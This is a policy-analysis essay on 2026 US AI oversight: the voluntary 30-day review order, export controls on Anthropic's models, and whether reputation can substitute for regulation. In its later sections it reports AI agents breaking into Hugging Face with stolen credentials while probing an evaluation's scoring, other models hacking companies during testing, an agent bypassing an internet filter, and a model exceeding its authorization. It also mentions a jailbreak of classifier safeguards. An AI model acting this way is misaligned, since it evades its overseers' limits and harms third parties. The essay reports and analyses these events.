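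Trump's officials disagreed about how far to go. An early, unsigned draft would reportedly have made review before release mandatory. By May the plan was voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and Trump was due to sign it on May 21. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) relays a Semafor report that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks each phoned him that morning or the night before. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day window would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. Trump called off the signing because he did not like "certain aspects" of the draft. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) describes that draft as broader than the order he eventually signed.

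Executives had lobbied for a review window of about two weeks, while national security officials wanted 90 days. The June 2 order allows up to 30 days. OpenAI had supported the longer draft, so the industry was not united against review.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He is only partly right, because the new order differs from Biden's, which gave officials a legal right to see companies' test results but not the models themselves. Trump's order provides for officials to access the models, but gives them no legal right to see either the models or the test results.

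### What the order covers

In the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave several agencies 60 days, until August 1, to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A model that was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. Sacks said he and the White House had agreed to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities, such as Mythos, and not every new version of an existing model.

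The framework lets a developer give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. Most news reports describe the 30 days as a period before public release, but the public may have to wait longer, because Trump set no limit on how long only the partners can use the model. He also set no minimum for the government's access, so a developer could give officials two days and still be within the framework.

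The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A White House official later told Axios that this bars any such requirement, but the wording only means that the section creates no new power to license models. A later section preserves any authority that departments already have by law. The Commerce Department already had an authority of that kind and used it ten days later.

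Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because labs could now comply without delaying their releases. In the release-date model used earlier, he would be right about a developer that already planned to test for 6.4 weeks, since officials could work alongside its staff for 30 days, or about 4.3 weeks, without delaying the launch. A full 90-day review would delay that developer by more than six weeks. A company under heavier competitive pressure, which would test for only two weeks, would be delayed by a little over two weeks even with the 30-day review. The two-week review that executives had asked for would have delayed neither company.

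This reasoning assumes that officials can test a version close to the one the public will get. If the developer is still changing its safeguards in the last week, officials have to test again or accept results for an older version. The law firm Skadden was less confident than Sacks. Its briefing *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days.

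### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. The same day, it gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The two share one underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent hacking attempts.

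On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to DW. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* traces Lutnick's letter to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Lutnick did not rely on the June order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not have to.

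Lutnick acted after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

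The Commerce Department eased the controls in stages. In a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, it dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organizations named in an annex and for foreign nationals working at those organizations or at Anthropic. This let Anthropic restore the model to some American organizations after June 26. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

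The public had access to Fable 5 for three days, lost it for 19 and then regained it. Government review did not delay the launch. The interruption came from a power that predates Biden's AI order and that Trump's deregulation had not changed. It is unclear whether the interruption made anyone safer. Anthropic says the new classifier blocked one way of getting help that people could also get from rival models. The company had an interest in making the flaw look small, but it also says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

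### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved customers

OpenAI was already previewing its next major model, GPT-5.6, with the government when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the previews began about a month before the model's limited launch and included meetings that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held at the White House in early June.

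Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity policy and the other of science policy, then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to Altman on June 24 and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

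On June 26, OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, and two smaller versions. It had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI limited the preview at the government's request and that this should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Altman as saying that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

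CAISI carried out more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI launched all three versions publicly on July 9, 13 days after the limited preview began. Axios described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official disputed that, saying "No such permission is required or granted". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also called its limits voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation.

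OpenAI could legally have launched to everyone on June 26. But the Commerce Department had taken Fable 5 off the market two weeks earlier, and OpenAI had good reason to think it would lose more than two weeks if it refused the request.

The request delayed the public launch by at most 13 days, and possibly less, because OpenAI had its own reasons for a phased release. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack on its own. The company wrote that benchmarks cannot capture every way people may use a model, and it wanted to learn during the preview whether its safeguards blocked too much legitimate work.

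These dates partly support Sacks. The month of previews caused no visible delay, presumably because it overlapped with OpenAI's own preparations. The delay came afterward, while only approved partners had access. The June order sets no time limit for that phase. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that the wider release took less than 30 days, which is true counting from June 26, but the process took about six weeks from the first previews to the public launch.

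| Model | What happened | At whose instance | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited to selected organizations from April 2026 | Anthropic | The company's own choice |
| Claude Fable 5 | Public on June 9, suspended June 12, restored July 1 | Commerce Department | Export controls |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspended June 12, approved for some US organizations on June 26 | Commerce Department | Export controls |
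| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 companies from June 26, public on July 9 | Two White House offices | Government request, and partly OpenAI's own caution |

Google also restricted access at first when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, but that alone doesn't show that officials asked it to. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative before the June order existed, and a company can also limit access because it is short of computing power. Argon's restricted start would be an effect of the review only if Google had planned to open the model to everyone sooner.

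### Case-by-case decisions and written rules

The administration had promised to get out of the industry's way, but by mid-June Axios was describing a "shadow AI policy" of interventions aimed at single companies, with few published standards. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the government had shown it was willing to remove America's best models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly". Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* quoted Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complaining of "far too much confusion". Altman, whose model had just been through the review, called the process "very productive".

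The Fable 5 case is the critics' best evidence. Nobody had defined how serious a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) must be before the government should act. One source told Axios that an agreed standard might have prevented the export controls. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others can discover it. If Anthropic's tests of rival models are right, Amazon's technique would have scored low on added ability.

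Axios links the confusion to the repeal of Biden's reporting duty, a plausible but indirect connection. Anthropic's reports might not have mentioned this jailbreak, since Amazon's researchers found it. The duty could still have helped, because officials who had read companies' test results since 2024 would have known better what a normal jailbreak looks like.

The lack of expertise has other causes. Frazier, now at the Cato Institute, told Axios that the government had failed to recruit and keep technical staff. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do its work under Trump's AI Action Plan, but its operating budget is $15 million. With so few resources, CAISI may have to delay some reviews or test models less thoroughly if several labs finish models in the same month.

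Unpredictable intervention is harder to plan for than a fixed review window. A developer can allow for 30 days of review by handing over its model early, but that doesn't help if a letter arrives three days after launch. In the release-date model, the threat of suspension increases the developer's own loss from a dangerous release. With the testing speed used earlier (r = 0.25), a 25 percent larger loss would lead it to test for about 0.9 weeks longer. Altman seems to have drawn a similar lesson when he said, "You really want to be confident in your safety claims".

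That incentive works only if more testing makes suspension less likely. If officials suspend a model for something that weaker models can also do, a careful company is hardly safer from suspension than a careless one and has little reason to test for longer. The same is true if officials favor certain companies. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, told The Register that a government role in selecting partners could let officials punish companies that have a conflict with the administration. Anthropic already had such a conflict. The Defense Department had labeled it a supply chain risk shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, and the company had sued.

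Written rules also have drawbacks, because officials must set thresholds in advance and may set them in the wrong place. Biden's computing threshold, for example, would have covered a harmless large model and missed a dangerous small one. Case-by-case review lets officials concentrate on the few models that worry them. Anthropic still wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, even after going 19 days without its main new product.

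### The exemption for open-weight models

Since August 2026, the voluntary tests have excluded open-weight models. The exemption lets smaller firms that release such models avoid a process designed around the largest labs, but it is hard to justify by risk alone. Finding a flaw before release matters more for an open-weight model because its developer cannot recall it, and anyone who downloads it can try to train the safeguards away. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch off Fable 5 on the day Lutnick's letter arrived.

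However, attackers may be able to download a comparable Chinese model, whose developer is unlikely to have shown it to the US government before release. This argument is strongest for models that only match what is already available and weakest for the first open-weight model with a new ability, the kind of step-change Sacks said the order was meant to cover.

The exemption could also lead some developers to publish a model's weights to avoid review, although a company that earns its money by selling access to the model would give up a lot of revenue to save 30 days.

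### Deadlines in drug review

The FDA's record since the 1990s suggests how deadlines can affect government review. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide most applications by a deadline. The usual target was 12 months at first and later 10, with six months for priority drugs.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. They then counted the safety problems that appeared once drugs were on sale, comparing drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

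| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to other drugs | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the agency's most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because safety withdrawals are rare, so a few more or fewer would change the result considerably. The FDA disputed the figures, arguing that the study's data contained errors. The result may also reflect differences between the drugs, since reviewers did not choose at random which ones to approve late. The difficult cases may have both taken the longest and caused the most trouble afterward.

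If the study is right, a deadline can lead officials to approve a product they have not finished examining. Trump's June order formally avoids this, since officials approve nothing and the developer may release its model on day 31 whatever they think. But people may still mistake the end of a review for an approval. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, and Engadget wrote in a headline that OpenAI was getting "permission". A hurried test could then reassure customers about a model that officials had barely examined.

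### What 30 days can change

A voluntary 30-day window will rarely delay a launch by much. A careful developer loses no time if officials test in parallel, a hurried one loses perhaps two weeks, and one that declines to take part loses nothing. The longer interruptions of 2026 had other causes, so they provide little evidence about the window's effect. A delay of 13 days is also short compared with the months that companies spend training a model.

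The review could improve safety more than one would expect from such a short delay. Thirty days is about as long as the minimum in the EU's Code of Practice, and longer than METR or the UK's AI Security Institute had with any 2025 or 2026 model for which they disclosed the length of their access. Government testers can also use classified knowledge of real attacks, which those groups may not have. How much the testers find will depend on whether developers give them the full thirty days and whether CAISI has the resources to use them.

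Restricting a model to trusted partners also gives defenders a head start, which helps much less if it is short. In the earlier example, attackers would need 12 weeks on average to find a substitute. A 13-day head start, like that of GPT-5.6, would give defenders about a 35 percent chance of being ready in time, and a 90-day head start would give them about a 74 percent chance.

The order gives officials no way to act on what they learn. If they find a serious danger on the last day, they can ask the developer to wait, as they asked OpenAI, or use export controls, which restrict who may use a model and were not written to assess its safety. The 30-day window also opens only when a developer plans to share a model with outsiders. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in can happen before then, and a company that keeps its most capable model for its own use may never trigger the window.

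## Reputation as a substitute for regulation

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic postponed training runs and launches without a legal order. Supporters of deregulation can read these delays as proof that developers don't need rules to be careful, because a company that harms people loses their trust and their business. Economists worked out a version of this argument for ordinary goods in the 1980s, including the conditions under which it fails.

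### How reputation can keep quality up

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) explains why a company might supply good quality even when buyers cannot check it before they pay and no court will enforce the promise. In its model, buyers pay more than the product costs to make, and the company keeps earning that margin only while it keeps its word. If it cheats, it saves money once and then loses the margin for good.

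Carl Shapiro calculated how large the margin must be in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). Suppose that a careful product costs $100 a year to supply, a careless one costs $80, and buyers notice the difference after a year. Cheating saves the company $20 but costs it the margin in every later year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, those future margins are worth ten times the annual margin, so the company stays careful only if it earns at least $2 a year above cost. In Shapiro's formula, the price must be at least

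c + r(c − c₀),

where c is the cost of the careful product, c₀ the cost of the careless one and r the interest that builds up before buyers notice. With a one-year lag the price is $102. With a five-year lag, r is 61 percent and the price rises to about $112.

For a single decision, such as whether to skip a set of safety tests, the condition can be written as

d·V > G,

where d is the chance that outsiders find out, V is the value of the future business the company would then lose, and G is what it gains by skimping. If skipping the tests is worth $300 million and exposure would cost $5 billion, the company runs the tests only if the chance of detection is above 6 percent.

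For the largest developers, V could be much more than $5 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at around $1.3 trillion in late November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If a scandal wiped out 4 percent of that, or $52 billion, a detection chance of 0.6 percent would be enough to deter the company. But a developer that expects a few weeks' lead to decide who dominates the industry may also put G, the gain from skimping, in the billions.

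### When the mechanism fails

Reputation can substitute for regulation only if outsiders can observe safety. A customer can tell that a chatbot is slow but not that its developer skipped a safety test. If only an accident would reveal the skipped tests, then d, the added chance that skipping them damages the company's reputation, is no higher than the added risk of an accident. Suppose that skipping the tests saves $300 million and raises the risk of an accident from 2 percent to 6 percent, and that the reputational damage would cost the company $5 billion. The expected loss from skipping them is 4 percent of $5 billion, or $200 million, which is $100 million less than the company saves.

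For reputation to deter carelessness, the public must also blame the right company, and soon. If people cannot tell developers apart, an accident at one of five companies may cost each $1 billion instead of costing the careless one $5 billion. Companies also give less weight to a loss that is years away. The table uses a discount rate of 15 percent a year, with G still at $300 million.

| Situation | Loss to the careless company, in today's money | Detection chance needed |
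|---|---|---|
| Immediate loss, all of it on the company at fault | $5 billion | 6% |
| Loss arrives after five years | $2.5 billion | 12% |
| Five companies share the loss equally | $1 billion | 30% |
| Five companies share it, after five years | $0.5 billion | 60% |

Finally, the company and its customers must be able to survive the harm. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so it has no more to fear from a trillion-dollar disaster than from a smaller one that bankrupts it. After a bad enough catastrophe, there may be no customers left to punish the company. A company that is already failing also has little future business to protect. Reputation therefore deters moderate, visible harms better than the rare disasters that safety researchers worry about most.

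Rules can make reputation work better. If the law in Shapiro's example banned any product that costs less than $90 to make, cheating would save only $10. The price needed to keep the company honest would then fall from $102 to $101, or from $112 to $106 if buyers take five years to notice. A minimum standard lowers G, and a disclosure law like California's SB 53 raises d. Repealing either one would remove a legal duty and also weaken the reputational pressure that was supposed to replace it.

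### The Hugging Face incident

The most severe test of developers' reputations in 2026 came in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

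The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own AI was responsible.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he argued that a more capable swarm of agents, equally out of control, could have caused a catastrophe, and that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

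Other developers soon had incidents of their own to report. KTVU lists three:

- On July 30, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations, which it did not name.
- On August 5, Meta said its Muse model had hacked another company during testing by Irregular, a security startup.
- On September 18, Google said Gemini had hacked three companies in May. It disclosed this after the *Wall Street Journal* made inquiries.

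These cases are mixed evidence on whether outsiders can observe safety. The public found out about the incidents, but in OpenAI's case the victim detected the attack, and in Google's case disclosure took four months and followed a newspaper's questions. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records. Similar incidents might have gone unnoticed if the company had searched less thoroughly or the victim had been less watchful.

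Developers could also spread the blame. Meta attributed its incident to a "misconfiguration" during Irregular's tests. Anthropic told investors that an outside testing partner had left internet access on despite instructions to turn it off, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Both explanations may be true, but customers cannot easily tell from them how careful either developer was.

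Anthropic also sees other companies' mistakes as a risk to its business. In the list of main risks it had to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, it warned that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if its own models did no harm (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the passage). A careful developer in that position gets only part of the benefit of its care, but it has a strong reason to want its rivals to be careful.

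There is little sign that customers punished OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the blogger thezvi describes Anthropic as struggling relative to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, when the attack happened, and attributes this to the quality of the two companies' models. Some customers may have left OpenAI over the attack, but too few to stand out. If buyers care mostly about which model works best, V is smaller than the size of these companies suggests.

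### Delays that no law required

OpenAI slowed its training anyway. On August 18 it said it had taken a two-week pause from the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28.

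A second pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later it emerged that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do.

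Anthropic's delays are harder to establish because news reports differ about what it postponed. Amodei published a second essay on November 30. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic was delaying the public release of its latest model by six weeks. Lotz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the six-week delay applied to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model.

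Lotz is right. Amodei describes three separate delays, and the passage Johnson himself quotes covers the other two without giving a length for either.

| Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned run until August 28 | Safety after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent got around a limit on internet access |
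| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded what it was authorized to do |
| Anthropic, autumn | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | Protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | The classifiers that block misuse were not good enough |
| Anthropic, autumn | Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, monitoring and controls |

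Anthropic could not have sold the postponed model in December because it had not begun to train it. The delay pushes back a launch that was probably months away, and Anthropic could recover some of the time by working faster later. Pausing a general release, by contrast, keeps a finished model from customers who would pay for it.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

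*Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It also notes that Anthropic kept shipping products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. But it accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October 26 filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. So the best outside evidence that a voluntary delay took place comes from a disclosure law that protects investors.

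### Who can check a promise

Outsiders can check published promises more easily than training schedules, but someone has to do the checking. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs that a model might need them, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level safeguards without having done all of this. A journalist noticed, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the main list of policy changes did not flag the dropped promise, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

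Anthropic has since brought in embedded evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, who are supposed to have access like that of employees and so could confirm whether a training run was really delayed. METR has already published one finding that a company worried only about its image might have preferred to withhold. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI.

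thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement with evaluators when the findings become embarrassing, which is when outsiders most need them.

### Other reasons to wait

A delay without a legal order isn't necessarily a response to reputation. The alternatives matter here because deregulation would affect them differently.

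Developers may have delayed releases because they feared new laws. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority if his party won, and it had won by the end of November. Developers had also seen the Commerce Department take Fable 5 off the market in June. A company might slow down to show legislators that a strict law is unnecessary, or to avoid an incident that would make one certain. If this was the main motive, the delays are evidence that the threat of regulation works, and a believable promise never to regulate would remove that threat.

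The timing fits OpenAI's pauses only loosely, because each followed a specific failure. Anthropic decided on its pretraining delay before October 26, more than a week before the election. It first disclosed the delay among the risks to its business, warning that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. A company trying to impress Congress would probably have disclosed the delay somewhere more visible, as Anthropic did a month later.

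Real concern about the models is a simpler explanation for much of this. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack, and his belief that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. OpenAI had direct evidence that it could not reliably contain its agents. A business also has little use for an agent that takes unauthorized actions, so OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra even if no outsider had heard about the test results.

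Some people doubt that the concern is sincere. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear to win rules that would hurt its competitors. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, writing that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". Sacks and Albergotti could both be partly right, because a sincere belief can also be good for business. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of sincerity than a call for regulation, because delaying required more sacrifice.

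Security best explains the pretraining delay in particular. According to the October filing, Anthropic was guarding against theft of its weights and intellectual property. A developer bears most of the direct loss from such a theft, since a thief could copy in a day what took months and a lot of money to train, so it would have reason to improve its defenses even if customers, legislators and employees ignored the risk. This would also explain why Anthropic acted alone after narrowing its pledge to pause in February. Thezvi reads the filing to mean that, apart from the embedded evaluators, Anthropic will pace its development only if the whole industry does.

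Reputation may still have mattered, perhaps more with employees than with customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices pressure the rest. He asks new recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

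Anthropic had reason to worry about its standing with AI specialists. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. On November 19, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A developer that depends on a few thousand specialists, many of whom care about safety, could lose a lot if they left. But specialists who leave for a less careful rival take their skills with them, so this pressure is strongest when they can move to a safer employer.

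Amodei doesn't think such pressure is enough. He writes in the essay, as quoted by thezvi, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### Anthropic's share price on November 30

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei published the essay and closed at $106.45. The rise does not show that investors reward caution, because it had several other possible causes.

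AI shares generally rose that day. Alphabet, Google's owner, gained more than 7 percent and the data-center company CoreWeave almost 9, according to CNA's *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*. According to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026), Anthropic's shares had also risen about 11 percent on the previous trading day and were up by more than 3 percent before the market opened on Monday. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was about to add the company, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. Rumors had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts were dismissive, but such rumors can still affect a share price.

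The pretraining delay had also been public for five weeks by then. If the essay did raise the price, the reason may have been something else in it, such as the assurance that no security incident had caused the delay.

Economists usually isolate the effect of an announcement with an event study. They use months of past prices to estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then check whether its movement on the day was unusually large. But Anthropic had traded for only six days before November 30, and its price had swung widely. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), a German investors' report, gives a first price of $111.50 on November 19, a low of $73.85 on November 25 and a close of $121.04 on December 3. Given swings of that size, a gain of 15.9 percent isn't clearly unusual.

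Even a clean result would not measure V, which in the reputation model is what a company loses when outsiders catch it skimping. Estimating V would require data on how share prices change after lapses become public, across many lapses.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

When one company's accident hurts every company's reputation, the industry has a reason to police itself. American nuclear power is the best-known case of this working. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

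The country's nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Joseph Rees called his history of it *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because each company's future depended on the worst-run plant in the country. All operators belong to INPO, which works roughly as follows:

1. It writes detailed standards for running a plant and circulates reports of mishaps so that others can learn from them.
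2. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities spends around two weeks inspecting each plant.
3. INPO gives the plant a grade, which the public does not see but the chief executives of the other utilities do.
4. The industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

INPO thus solves several problems in the reputation model. Its inspectors can see what the public cannot, which raises d. They also identify which plant is at fault before an accident happens. A chief executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to face people whose own companies are at risk because of that plant.

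The industry's record improved a great deal. Automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the 2000s. INPO's share of the improvement is unknown, because every operator joined and there is no comparison group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after the accident, and the operators gained experience.

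Rees argues that INPO's influence depended on the regulator behind it. INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting it to change enough. In March 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism was much more effective after the shutdown. The institute sent the utility's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

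From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared reactors that changed hands with those that did not. She found that safety did not get worse after the sales, as critics had feared it would, and that some measures improved. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so an owner in a competitive market has a reason to prevent minor faults that could force a shutdown. However, the states had deregulated only the electricity business. The Commission's safety rules and INPO's inspections continued throughout, so the result does not show what would have happened without them.

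Unlike AI developers, most nuclear utilities had a local monopoly when they founded INPO, and they lost nothing by teaching one another. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill proposed a similar institute for offshore drilling in 2011, but recognized that oil companies compete and guard their technology. AI developers do both even more than oil companies.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

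The chemical industry tried to police itself with weaker enforcement. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster damaged trust in chemical companies generally. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care program in the United States a few years later. Members had to adopt a set of principles and six codes of practice covering areas such as pollution and process safety. In the program's first decade, companies reported their own progress without having to get it independently verified, and the association did not punish those that fell behind.

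Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used 1987 to 1996 data on more than 3,000 chemical facilities from the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions. After weighting each chemical by its toxicity, they compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. They then compared members of Responsible Care with companies that had not joined.

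King and Lenox found that companies with higher emissions for their size were more likely to be members. After the program began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The researchers concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from a program's reputation without doing the work it requires.

Companies chose whether to join the program, so the comparison is not an experiment, and members might have done even worse had they not joined. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for this self-selection. In one paper from 2013 they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic emissions by about 16 percent, and in another that it cut accidents by more than two thirds. These results fit the reputation model reasonably well, because an explosion is sudden, public and easy to trace to its owner, whereas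 a slow release of chemicals harms people years later and may have many possible sources.

### Where the White House Accord fits

The White House Accord of September 2026 has features of both programs.

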